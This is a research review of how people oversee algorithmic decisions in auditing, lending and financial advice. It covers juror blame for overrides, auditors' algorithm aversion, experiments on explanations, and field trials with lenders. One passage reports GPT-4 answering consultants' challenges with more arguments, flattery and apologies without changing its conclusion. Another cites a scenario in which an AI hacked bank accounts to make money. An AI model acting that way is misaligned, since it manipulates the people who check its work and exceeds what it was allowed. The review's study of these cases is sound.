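Jurors also consider how objective the auditor seems. Libby and Witz (2024), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the effect of independence conflicts*, ran two experiments about audit firms that had or had not been careful to appear independent of their client. An apparent conflict of interest affected jurors' judgments of liability much less when AI rather than a human auditor had performed the procedures. Using AI helped the auditor seem objective, which helped preserve jurors' trust in the audit. Libby and Witz did not study overrides, but extrapolating from their results, an override might look worst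 when it comes from someone with an interest in the result, such as a loan officer paid per loan.

How carefully the person worked may also matter. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that when a radiologist makes an error while using AI, the number of times she reviewed the case affects how liable people think she is. But according to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a double reading would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

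Some of the blame jurors assign may have little to do with the decision aid. *Evidence on how different interventions affect juror assessment of auditor legal culpability* (Brown, Majors and Peecher, 2020) cites earlier research showing that jurors judge audit firms too harshly when fraud comes to light after the auditor has approved the accounts. Comparing blame across conditions in these experiments is therefore more informative than looking at the level of blame in any one condition.

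### What auditors do with the advice

If auditors expect jurors to punish overrides, the threat of a lawsuit should make them follow their aids more closely. Gomaa, Hunton and Rose (2008), in *The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance*, tested this with 118 audit practitioners, who relied more on an aid's recommendations when the risk of litigation was high. They also relied more on the aid when the client's internal controls were risky, which suggests that auditors may follow an aid in risky cases because they want to get the answer right, rather than to avoid blame. The experiment shows that legal pressure increases reliance, but not that the extra reliance makes audits worse.

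Other auditors give a machine too little weight. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) asked auditors to evaluate a bank's estimate of its future loan losses. A 2019 working-paper version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the case in detail. The participants were 170 senior associates at the four largest audit firms, who averaged about four years' experience. Only 4% had worked with AI on an audit.

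Each participant took charge of the audit of an invented bank, Heartland National. The audit firm's loan grades implied that Heartland had overstated its earnings by $28 million. The dispute was over the value of the property securing the loans. The audit firm had used three indices of commercial property prices to update old valuations, and Heartland had used only the two most aggressive. The bank's managers were confident in their method and preferred to make no adjustment.

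Half the participants learned that the firm's evidence came from its human valuation specialists, and the other half that it came from its AI system, Amadeus. The evidence and the firm's endorsement were the same for both groups. The researchers also varied whether the bank had updated its property values by applying market data uniformly or by relying on the judgment of its loan officers and credit analysts.

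| How the bank updated its property values | Average adjustment after human specialists' evidence | Average adjustment after AI evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform use of market data | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Judgment of bank staff | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

When the bank's method looked systematic, auditors who received the AI's evidence asked for little more than half the adjustment that the others did. When the method was visibly subjective, the source of the evidence made no statistically significant difference. This algorithm aversion appeared only when the auditors had a respectable-looking alternative to the machine's answer. The managers could still choose which indices to use, so the alternative was not really more objective.

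When asked whether their firm considered the source credible, the auditors gave the AI, Amadeus, 5.6 out of 7 and the specialists 5.9, which is not a significant difference. The AI's involvement did not make them think better of the bank's evidence either. They rated the systematic method as better evidence whether the AI or the specialists had contradicted it. But a good opinion of that evidence reduced their adjustments more when the AI had contradicted it, a difference that a questionnaire about trust would probably have missed.

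The finding that aversion depends on the bank's method is fragile. The researchers excluded 29 people who failed checks on whether they had taken in the details of the case. With everyone included, the interaction between source and method is no longer significant (one-tailed p = 0.16).

Aversion also varies with the tool and the user. *Auditors trust adaptive AI more when uncertainty rises* (Gies Business, 2025) reports that auditors rely more on algorithms that learn than on static ones when a task is hard to predict. A sense of ownership may matter too. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* describes research in which auditors were less likely to follow up red flags from analytical tests they had not helped to develop. This is closer to a dislike of other people's tools, though it could be mistaken for a dislike of machines.

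The people being audited seem to react differently. In research summarised by the Wisconsin School of Business, financial managers decided how far to accept an auditor's valuation of a patent. Managers whose companies used AI accepted a value nearly 20% closer to the auditor's recommendation when the evidence came from AI than when it came from a person.

### Self-affirmation as a remedy

One explanation for auditors' aversion to AI is that it makes experienced people feel inadequate. Moone (2026) reports in *How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* that Mark Peecher, Sebastian Stirnkorb, Isaac Yamoah and Christian Pietsch tested this with highly experienced auditors in the Netherlands. Before working through an audit case on paper, some auditors wrote about their strongest professional skills and others about their weakest. A second experiment added a neutral group, who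 described what they had seen on their way to work.

Auditors who had written about a weakness were more likely to severely discount good AI-supported advice. Those who had written about their strengths, which had nothing to do with AI, relied on the advice much more. The researchers suspect that many auditors already feel inadequate when their firms keep stressing AI skills, and they suggest that firms say "skill building" instead of "upskilling". They write in a 2026 article for the Illinois CPA Society that they had expected to find doubts about algorithms or their opacity, but found a defensive reaction to the demand for new skills.

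The advice in these experiments was good, so relying on it more was an improvement. The exercise might make auditors more open-minded, in which case they should also become better at rejecting bad advice, or it might only make them more agreeable. A test with faulty advice could show which is true, and a firm should want to see one before it gives the exercise to people whose job is to catch a model's errors.

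### How fear of blame and aversion can coexist

Fear of blame and algorithm aversion can affect the same auditor. Aversion makes her think the algorithm is less likely to be right, while fear changes how strong its evidence must be before she acts on it, as the penalty does in McLaughlin and Spiess's theory.

An auditor might normally demand a correction if she thinks the client's figure is at least 50% likely to be wrong. A human specialist's report would bring her to 70%, but the same report from an AI would bring her only to 45%, so she would let the client's figure stand. If investors have just sued a rival firm over a similar estimate, she may start demanding corrections at 40%. She would then follow the AI even though she still distrusts it. An observer would diagnose aversion to the AI before the lawsuit and excessive deference to it afterward.

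Auditors also face pressure from clients. In the Heartland case, going against the AI meant giving the client more of what it wanted. An unhappy client would complain that week, while a lawsuit over the accounts would come years later, if at all. An auditor in that position may set the AI's evidence aside despite fearing blame. The experiment had no real client, so it cannot show how much this pressure adds to aversion.

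Concern for reputation can also discourage auditors from relying on an aid. In Weitzner's theory, relying on an algorithm makes a worker look less able, and he cites evidence that patients give lower ratings to doctors who use computerised recommendations. An auditor may therefore want her colleagues, who are usually the only people watching, to see her exercising judgment, but want a jury to see that she followed the aid.

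### Loan officers, advisers and their employers

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare the blame for a loan officer or financial adviser who overrode a model with the blame for one who accepted its output. The closest work is *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments on bank lending with about 1,800 people recruited online. Participants read about a two-member team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending them more than they could repay, and then divided the responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100.

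People assigned more responsibility to a human whose teammate was an AI than to one whose teammate was another human. In the second experiment, 602 participants gave an employee paired with an AI about 65 points of responsibility and one paired with a colleague 51 to 54. It made little difference whether the team had falsified clients' finances or just misnumbered some files. Participants saw the AI as less autonomous than a human teammate, which explained a little under half of the effect.

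The pattern held when participants imagined themselves as the employee. In the first experiment, they gave themselves 48 points with an AI teammate and 41 with a human one. An AI may therefore be a poor scapegoat for a reviewer who accepts its mistakes. But the researchers never varied whether the employee had followed the AI, so the results cannot show whether accepting its output would still have been safer than overriding it.

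*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found a tiny effect in the same direction. When someone followed advice to behave selfishly, observers shifted about two points less responsibility onto an AI adviser than onto a human one.

People blame an AI more when the AI itself chooses the harmful act. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user asked an AI to make money and it hacked bank accounts. Participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) notes similarly mixed results in research on automated driving, where the machine gets less blame than the human in some comparisons and more in others. A loan reviewer who signs off each decision is probably more like the employee in Nyilasy and colleagues' experiments than the user whose AI hacked the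 accounts.

There is even less evidence about advisers. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) studied a human adviser whom an AI corrected, and its results suggest that people still held the adviser responsible. But the researchers inferred this from trust ratings and didn't ask about responsibility, and the AI was right every time it intervened.

Mock verdicts also may not predict what employers punish. In the shipping case, the defendant was the audit firm, which would itself have decided whether to punish the auditor who made the decision. The participants didn't know the auditor, spent an average of 27 minutes on the task and saw only one failure. A manager sees many of a reviewer's decisions and may know why she made them, but he may also have chosen the model she overrode.

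The gap is widest in lending. If the baker defaults, nobody is likely to sue the loan officer who granted his loan against the model's advice. She has to worry instead about her manager and whoever sets her bonus. A more relevant experiment would give bank managers two files on the same defaulted loan, one in which the officer followed the model and one in which she overrode it, and ask them to decide what happens to her in each case.

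## Experiments on spotting a model's errors, and what explanations do

Fear of blame can stop a reviewer from overriding a wrong output only if she has noticed the error. The usual way to help her notice is to explain how the model reached its output, since people can hardly question a decision they don't understand. Researchers have tested this by showing people right and wrong outputs with different explanations. Some explanations helped people catch one kind of error but made them worse at catching another.

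### Five credit card decisions

In *Credit where credit is due*, an FCA research note, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 UK adults five decisions on credit card applications. Participants imagined being the applicant. They read a profile, which they were to treat as true, and a message from the lender that gave the result and explained how an algorithm had helped to reach it. Then they accepted or challenged the decision. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make errors and paid them for each correct answer.

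The researchers built a simple model from real credit files to predict missed payments, and used it to judge which decisions were right. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) gives the details of each applicant.

| Applicant | Main facts | Decision | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Earns £40,000, no debts with collectors, uses 11% of credit limit | Accepted | Right |
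| B | Earns £21,117, four debt collection accounts, uses 96% of limit | Refused | Right |
| C | Same as A, but the lender's data show a debt collection account | Refused | Wrong, because of false data |
| D | Earns £180,000, one debt collection account, uses 11% of limit | Refused | Wrong, because it rests on one fact |
| E | Earns £280,000, one late payment, uses 80% of limit | Refused | Wrong, because it ignores relevant facts such as income |

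Applicant C has an obvious error on file, while the refusals of D and E come from systematic errors in the algorithm's logic.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four explanations. The simplest listed the six facts available to the algorithm, with the source of each and the average for past applicants. A "features-based" table showed only the facts the algorithm had used, how important each was, and whether it had helped or hurt the application. A combined table added the sources and averages to the features-based table. The fourth explanation was the combined table plus the exact rule the algorithm had applied.

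| Correct response | Plain list | Combined table | Combined table and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the approval of A | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| Accept the refusal of B | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| Challenge the refusal of C | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenge the refusal of D | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenge the refusal of E | 51% | 36% | 31% |

Nearly everyone caught the false debt, whichever explanation they had. Far fewer caught the errors in the algorithm's logic, D and E. Compared with the plain list, the fullest explanation lowered detection of these errors by 18 and 20 points, while the features-based table alone lowered it by 6 points for D and 11 for E.

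For D, participants given the fuller explanations objected to the flaw less often than those given the plain list, which is surprising because the fuller explanations exposed it. Their table had a single row, for debt collection accounts, so participants could see that the algorithm had considered nothing else. Those with the plain list could only guess at this.

### Checking the rule instead of judging it

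One of Belton and colleagues' two hypotheses concerns how much errors stand out. For applicant C, the plain list had six rows and the features-based table had one, so the false debt was easier to find in the table. This fits earlier work they cite by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in which extra information made a model's mistakes harder to detect. The hypothesis can't explain the results for applicants D and E, where the shorter tables did worse.

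They suggest that in those cases the explanations acted as confirmatory information. A participant who sees the algorithm's logic may check whether the lender followed it and forget to ask whether it makes sense. In their words, participants may have "just viewed themselves as judges of whether it had been enforced".

The lender refused applicants B, C and D under the same rule, which excluded anyone with a debt collection account opened in the last 24 months. Someone who checked only whether the lender had applied the rule correctly would rightly accept B's refusal, rightly challenge C's because the debt was false, and wrongly accept D's. Participants who saw the rule leaned towards judging this way, although 59% still objected to D's refusal.

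A simpler explanation for part of the drop is that participants may have missed the error on applicant E because the message no longer pointed towards it. The plain list came with a warning that the algorithm did not always consider everything on it, which was almost a hint about E. It also showed E's income of £280,000 beside an average of £43,166. The other explanations left income out because the algorithm had not used it, so participants had to notice it in the profile.

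Comparing the combined table with and without the rule avoids this problem, since neither version had the warning or the income. Adding the rule lowered detection by 12 points for D, 5 for E and 2 for C. This is the experiment's best evidence that stating a model's logic can discourage people from questioning it. Belton and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish why. Participants may have thought a lender is entitled to a strict policy on unpaid debts, especially as the message said it would reconsider only for a "valid, appropriate reason". A bank's own reviewer might feel freer to say that the policy had produced a silly result.

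The explanations also affected how people felt about the task. Among those who saw the plain list, 62% thought they had enough information. With the combined table and rule, this rose by 16 points, which is worrying because reviewers who think they have enough information may stop looking for more. Confidence rose by 4 points from 72%, but the question asked how confident people would feel about disagreeing with a decision if they thought it was wrong, and people can become more willing to object while finding fewer decisions to object to.

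Participants who challenged a decision chose their reason from a set of options. For applicant E, 61% of challengers with the plain list correctly said that the algorithm had ignored something important, compared with 44% of those with the rule. Multiplying these by the detection rates, about 31% of everyone with the plain list both challenged the decision and identified the fault, compared with about 14% of those with the rule. For C's false debt, the fuller explanations raised the share of challengers who identified the fault from 69% to nearly 80%. Correct reasons matter to a bank whose validators pool overrides to find faults that no single file reveals, because the validators use the recorded reasons to decide where to look.

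### How much of this applies to a reviewer

The participants were consumers, and each judged only five cases. They had no manager or backlog, and they weren't accountable for bad loans. Three of the five decisions were wrong, which is presumably a far higher error rate than in a working bank. People who expect errors probably look harder for them, so a reviewer who has just accepted two hundred sound outputs might do worse.

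Only the error about C could be checked objectively. For D and E, "wrong" means that the refusal disagreed with the researchers' prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment. A sensible person might refuse applicant E a card despite his high income, because he had paid late once, was using 80% of a £2,000 limit and had paid off only 2% of the credit.

*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024), a methodological critique, describes a hypothetical study in which people decide whether to book flights with advice from an AI that predicts delays. The participants never learn whether their decisions were right or how likely the AI is to be correct about a given flight. If they follow wrong advice more often when it comes with an explanation, the researchers may conclude that explanations cause over-reliance, but even a perfectly rational person could not have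 known which advice to reject.

By that standard, the 49% who did not challenge E's refusal were not necessarily over-relying on the algorithm. But because the researchers assigned the explanations at random and showed every group the same profiles, the difference between the groups still indicates that seeing the rule made people less likely to object to this kind of decision. That is a harm only if the researchers were right about applicants like E.

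The experiment also gives some support to the worry that reviewers override too often. With the plain list, up to 6% of participants failed to accept the correct refusal of B, including those who answered "I don't know". Suppose a reviewer rejects 6% of right outputs and 51% of wrong ones, as with E. Her overrides would remove more mistakes than they added only if the model was wrong in over 10% of cases. If she saw the rule and performed like the participants who did, that threshold would be about 18%.

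IBM research on filtering payment fraud alerts supports this. In a summary of a seminar on human control of algorithms, the engineering school Télécom Paris reports that using the algorithm was counterproductive when its performance was below 70%, and that human intervention made the results worse when it was above 80%. These thresholds depend on the task and the reviewers' skill, so a lender should not adopt them unchanged.

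### Bad investment advice with a good explanation

The ACPR and Télécom Paris ran a similar test with savers. French law requires anyone selling a life insurance contract, a common way to invest in France, to justify their advice based on the client's circumstances. Online robo-advisers have to do this automatically. *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts* (Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell, 2023) examined whether such explanations help people decide.

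The ACPR's *La motivation du conseil par les robo-advisors* (2023) describes an experiment using Robex, a simplified robo-adviser built for the purpose. Robex asked about matters such as the client's age, goals, experience and aversion to risk, scored each answer for risk using rules that drew on advice from ACPR supervisors, and proposed one of five fictitious contracts. One version of Robex gave suitable advice, while another proposed something too risky or too cautious for the client. The 256 participants, mostly novices in finance, had to say whether the proposal suited them.

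A quarter of the participants received no explanation. The others saw a chart linking their circumstances to the proposed level of risk, a version of the chart that let them change some answers and see how the advice changed, or the same information presented as a text-message conversation. With the two versions of Robex, this made eight groups of 32 people.

The explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding of the proposal or their ability to tell suitable from unsuitable advice. The conversational format increased trust in Robex's wrong proposals. Participants understood wrong proposals less well than right ones but did not necessarily reject them. Those with less education had the most trouble understanding a wrong proposal and were more inclined to accept it.

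The finding about trust deserves more weight than the failure to find a benefit, because a comparison of such small groups could easily miss a modest benefit. If an explanation raised the share of people who gave the right answer from 50% to 70%, a comparison of two groups of 32 would detect the improvement less than 40% of the time.

It is also unclear why the conversation raised trust. In her seminar slides, *Quel degré de contrôle*, Bertrand (2023) suggests that people may have found the format familiar or treated the program as if it were human. She also notes that the charts were more concise but sometimes hard to read. In her list of the law's three aims, she puts question marks beside helping clients to understand and helping them to judge how far to trust the advice, but not beside making the distributor more responsible.

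*Seeing Through the Algorithm* (Louafi, 2025) reports a later trial with 4,646 prospective clients of a leading French robo-adviser. Some were randomly chosen to see a chart of the factors behind their recommended risk profile. The trial included no planted errors, so it tested how people respond to ordinary advice, not whether they can catch a mistake.

### When the explanation is fluent prose

Language models can now write a justification for almost any output, and firms have started giving these texts to the people who check alerts. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system in live use for detecting money mules, people whose accounts pass on criminals' money. An early version gave analysts a risk score and a chart of SHAP values, which estimate how much each input raised or lowered the score. Analysts found the charts, which had labels such as "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum",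 slow to read.

The developers then had a language model turn the chart into sentences, for instance that money coming into the account had spiked compared with its longer-term level. Analysts reported that this helped them form a first hypothesis faster about whether an alert deserved a closer look, which is a real benefit for people with a long queue of alerts. But the developers report no test of whether analysts noticed when an alert was wrong, and a quick first hypothesis has drawbacks as well as benefits if it comes from the model's own explanation.

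Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, though with members of the public. The 320 participants predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which were right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw only the predictions, while others also read explanations that were neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The instructions for the persuasive versions told the model to decide first and then argue for its decision.

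The explanations made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They did not measurably change the share of decisions people got right. Further, unplanned analysis suggested that the more persuasive texts might also have slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. These results came even though participants learned the correct answer after every case, which loan reviewers rarely do.

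Measuring only a reviewer's accuracy can hide a decline in her ability to catch a model's errors. Suppose a model is right in 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a reviewer follows it 80% of the time, whether or not it is right. She gets 62 cases right and catches six of the 30 errors. If a well-written explanation leads her to follow it 90% of the time, she gets 66 right but catches only three errors.

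Results differ on how much written explanations matter. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that adding a language model's analysis did not significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on an AI's recommendation, whether they received the analysis all at once or in stages. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that an AI's answer alone had little influence on people's moral choices, but when people also saw its reasoning, they conformed about as much as people under social pressure from other humans. A good argument may have more influence in a moral dilemma because participants have no correct answer to look up.

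A reviewer can also question a language model directly instead of relying on a fixed explanation. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers recorded all 4,339 prompts. When the consultants asked for clarification or pointed out inconsistencies, the model tended to produce more figures and arguments for its original answer. If they persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, usually without changing its conclusion.

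The consultants were professionals doing a business task, so the study is more relevant to finance than most. But its main evidence is about what the model wrote, and Walsh gives no figure for how many consultants dropped a justified objection. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so newer models may respond differently. Still, a reviewer who asks a model to defend its output is not getting an independent second opinion.

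### Explanations that people can check

Written explanations from a language model can also help people find errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who read its explanations recovered from 47.5% of its wrong answers, the highest rate of any group, and agreed with 89.2% of its right answers. They were the only group more accurate than the AI.

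This is probably because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text and see where the argument fails. A reviewer can't check the refusal of applicant E in the same way, because nothing in the file establishes how much a high income should count against a late payment. An explanation may therefore help most when it gives the reader something to verify. Even on the LSAT, participants missed more than half of the AI's errors.

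*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking whether court cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers with an AI assistant generally did better than either the assistant alone or unaided reviewers. They followed some wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided reviewers had judged correctly, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes, and the gains from its good recommendations outweighed the losses from its bad ones.

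Many studies count every agreement with a wrong output as reliance on it, but *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a person may have reached the same answer alone. If a reviewer would have misread the florist's accounts the same way without the model, her agreement with it is an error, but the model did not cause it. People in the FCA experiment and the robo-adviser study were not asked for a judgment before they saw the output.

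A model's explanation can also reveal that its answer is doubtful. *Exploring the Reliability of Self-explanation and its Relationship with Classification* (2025) found that the accuracy of language models' answers about financial text was related to whether their explanations were factually correct and logically sound. A reviewer who finds a false statement in an explanation therefore has a reason to distrust the answer, even if the false statement seems minor. This is a statistical relationship in the models' output, and it helps only reviewers who check the facts.

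Too little explanation can also cause problems. In *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, Commerford and Holman (2022) found that auditors given less specific explanations thought less deeply about the evidence and made judgments that suggested algorithm aversion. A more specific explanation might have helped in the Heartland case, where auditors discounted good evidence from an AI.

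Explanations can also keep people using a model after it performs badly. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) followed people who could use an algorithm's investment advice over 14 days. When the algorithm performed badly, participants who had received explanations of its accuracy or of the factors behind its advice were less likely to stop using it. They were right to continue if the bad result only reflected a volatile market, but if it was the first sign of a fault, the explanation kept them using a broken model.

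### Do reviewers invent reasons?

These experiments mostly measure whether people detect errors. Rationalisation, such as the reviewer citing "declining revenue" for the baker, is a separate problem, because she might invent a reason even when the output is right.

The FCA experiment does not show people rationalising. Participants who checked whether the lender had followed its rule relied on a true account of the algorithm, and they chose their own reasons from a prepared list. Still, checking the rule could be a step towards rationalisation. A reviewer who confirms that the baker's score follows from his trade and postcode knows the actual reason for the refusal, and may then treat it as a good one.

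The robo-adviser study is no closer a match, because Robex supplied the reasons. Explanations written by a language model also supply reasons, so a reviewer has less need to invent any. If the model decides first and then writes a justification, as Marusich and colleagues instructed theirs to do, the explanation may already be a rationalisation when the reviewer reads it.

More direct evidence comes from research on *choice blindness*, in which people fail to notice that someone has secretly switched their choice. In the original experiments, people picked the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers then handed them the other photograph. Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and many explained in detail why they preferred a face they had rejected.

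In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated this experiment with 50 people who compared pairs of answers from an AI. Companies collect such comparisons to train language models. Four times per person, Wu showed the rejected answer on the next page as the participant's choice and asked for a justification. Participants noticed 18 of the 200 switches, and 39 of the 50 people noticed none.

One pair of answers explained why people call Lucifer the morning star. A participant chose the answer about the planet Venus, then saw the other, which wrongly says that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised this second answer for giving "specific and accurate information". Other justifications were too vague to tell which answer they described, and some matched the answer the participant had actually chosen, so not every participant invented reasons for the new answer.

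Wu's study shows that people can sincerely argue for a conclusion they did not reach. It is weaker evidence about loan reviewers, because the participants believed they were defending their own choice, on an unfamiliar subject and with nothing at stake. A loan reviewer knows that the score came from a model and has the applicant's file in front of her. Her situation is more like theirs some months later, when an auditor asks why she refused the applicant and the file records the refusal as her decision.

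People may also be poor judges of how much a model has influenced them. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* cites research from 2023 in which people followed ChatGPT's moral advice but underestimated its effect and believed they had decided independently. A reviewer in that position would honestly but mistakenly report that her reasons were her own, so asking whether she had used her own judgment would not reveal the problem.

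Experiments are beginning to address how polished writing affects professionals. Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury (2026), in *Eclipsing Expertise*, propose giving experts AI-written analysis that contains a deliberate logical error and varying only how fluent the text is. They have published the design but no results. The experiment would test whether fluent writing keeps experts from detecting the error, not whether they invent reasons for a model's output. Evidence that reviewers in finance invent such reasons remains thin and mostly indirect.

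Wu's results also suggest that a warning might not be enough to stop people from missing switches in their own answers. Some participants described the switching in a questionnaire at the end, but even they had missed most of the switches, and nine of them had reported none at the time. A few may have noticed but said nothing, as a reviewer might to avoid trouble.

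## Field experiments with lenders and bank advisers

Field experiments test whether people improve on a model in a real business setting. In three trials with lenders, people who could adjust a model's output did better than the model alone, or than lenders with less freedom to adjust it. In a fourth trial, bankers often changed the model's advice without making it clearly better or worse. In a fifth, a car lender earned more on loans approved by a machine than on loans approved by its employees.

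### A slider that made overriding easier

Suppliers often act as lenders by letting business customers pay some weeks after delivery. For *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta worked with Credit2B, which scores such customers. Its neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time. Credit2B turns the prediction into a score and recommends a credit line, the most the supplier should let the customer owe.

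At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave an on-screen slider to a random half of 428 lenders. The slider started at the recommended credit line, and lenders could move it towards "conservative" or "aggressive" to reflect private knowledge of the customer. The other lenders saw the recommendation as before. Neither group knew about the experiment.

Lenders in both groups could already depart from the recommendation to some extent, but some needed a senior manager's approval. Most used Credit2B's report to document each loan. Moving the slider changed the credit line on the report, so the paperwork would match even when a lender overrode the model. In McLaughlin and Spiess's terms, the slider probably lowered the fixed cost of an override. It may also have lowered expected blame, since Credit2B had invited lenders to use their own judgment.

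Credit2B did not save the slider's movements, so nobody knows how often lenders moved it. Costello and colleagues inferred the slider's use from the gap between what a customer owed and the recommended line. That gap had averaged about 51% of the line, and it grew by 18 percentage points more among lenders with the slider than among those without it.

The slider did not lead lenders to extend more credit in total. Their increases were much larger than their cuts, so they must have offset a few large increases with many small cuts. Part of this difference in size arises because a lender can cut a line by at most 100% but can raise it by any amount. Lenders with the slider also moved credit away from the customers with the best scores.

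These large increases fit the responsibility asymmetry. If fear of blame had been holding lenders back, it should mostly have stopped them from lending more than the model recommended, and those overrides grew most when overriding became easier. But a wish to win sales would produce the same pattern, and the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

The researchers then followed payments for two months. The table gives the change among lenders with the slider, relative to the control group.

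| Customers | Share of credit newly overdue | Average Experian credit score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13 points lower | 2.8 points higher |
| Private firms without social media accounts | 18 points lower | 3.9 points higher |
| Private firms with social media accounts | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Publicly traded firms | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Firms with many suppliers | 25 points higher (weak evidence) | No clear difference |

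The benefit came from private firms with no social media presence, about which the model probably had the least data. Lenders seem to have drawn on soft information. They had recorded a comment about the customer for 18% of the loans on which they departed most from the model, compared with 6% of the others. One comment, similar to the florist's case, read "Heard rumor that they lost their largest customer".

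Customers with many suppliers paid later when lenders had more discretion. Lenders may have offered these customers generous credit to win business from rivals. Consistent with this, the customers' orders rose by an estimated 68% more than the control group's, although this estimate is very imprecise. A supplier might reasonably accept some late payment in return for more sales, but the model could not account for the extra sales because its developers had trained it only to predict payment.

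Two months is a short time to judge credit, and the researchers did not register the subgroups in advance. The subgroup estimates are also noisy. Overdue credit fell by 5 points among customers with few suppliers and rose by 25 among those with many, yet it fell by 13 across all customers, which is outside the range of the two groups that make up the total. The evidence for an overall improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence for which customers it came from. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

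### Microloan evaluators with fuller files and reasons

A reviewer who has soft information still has to know when it matters. In a field experiment with a large Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang (2025, *1 + 1 > 2?*) tested whether evaluators made better decisions with extensive information about an applicant, an explanation of the machine's recommendation, or both. Neither alone allowed evaluators to improve on the machine. When they had both, significantly fewer borrowers defaulted than when the machine decided by itself.

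Lu and Zhang attribute this to active rethinking, in which evaluators linked facts that had newly caught their attention with others they had overlooked. For example, an explanation might draw an evaluator's attention to the baker's fall in revenue. In a full file, she might connect the fall with an insurance payment for water damage. A thin file would give her nothing to connect it with, and without the explanation she might never have looked at the payment. The combination also narrowed gender gaps in the decisions.

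Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, varied the same two factors in another loan experiment, giving evaluators either limited or rich information, with or without the algorithm's rationale. Evaluators first made their own decisions, then saw the algorithm's recommendations and made final ones. The final decisions were better than those of either the evaluators or the algorithm alone. Showing the rationale reduced this benefit when information was limited and increased it when information was rich. Two of the researchers ran both experiments, so the agreement between the results is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams.

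ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* describes loan officers who were encouraged to evaluate the AI critically, but the treatments varied what they could see and did not include a prompt to disagree. In the accompanying interview, Lu explains that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from a fairly small number of corrections. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. Showing the rationale barely changed how often loan officers disagreed but helped them choose the right cases, so a bank that monitored only its override rate would have missed the improvement.

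Evaluators were best at choosing cases when the algorithm's recommendation seemed to conflict with the factors it highlighted. For example, it might recommend refusing an applicant even though most of those factors count in her favour, which gives the evaluator a specific reason to look again. Evaluators also disagreed with the algorithm because they made decisions differently, but Wang and colleagues found that these differences did not contribute to the benefit.

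The fairness result is that evaluators working with the algorithm turned away fewer applicants who would have repaid, without significantly increasing the number of loans that defaulted. This helps creditworthy applicants, but it doesn't show whether women and men, or any other groups, are treated equally.

Evaluators had to form an opinion before they saw the algorithm's, which may have contributed to the gains. Reviewers often receive the score with the file. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's summary of his research, describes a procurement experiment at a Chinese environmental technology firm in which buyers who directly received AI recommendations put in less effort and had higher costs.

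The same summary describes a microlending experiment in which some evaluators saw a short message presenting them as the main authority in the decision. They felt more responsible, processed information more deeply and used the AI's recommendations more selectively, and their decisions did not get worse. Feeling more responsible seems to have made them more careful, although the ACPR had feared it would make staff follow the algorithm. The reason may be that the message gave evaluators authority without threatening them with blame.

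### Bankers who had the final say

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large German savings bank that was considering personal loans as an investment for its customers. They trained a neural network on about a million past loans from a lending platform. The network used seven facts about each loan, such as the borrower's income and occupation, and correctly predicted 73% of the time whether the borrower would default.

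Twenty-seven bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then after seeing the AI's risk rating. They had the same seven facts as the AI and earned €10 for each correct recommendation out of two chosen at random. Their final recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of cases, up from about 58% before they saw its rating.

The bankers' final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, but the difference was not statistically significant. Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not reduce quality. With so few bankers, though, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 8 points in accuracy to a gain of about 2.

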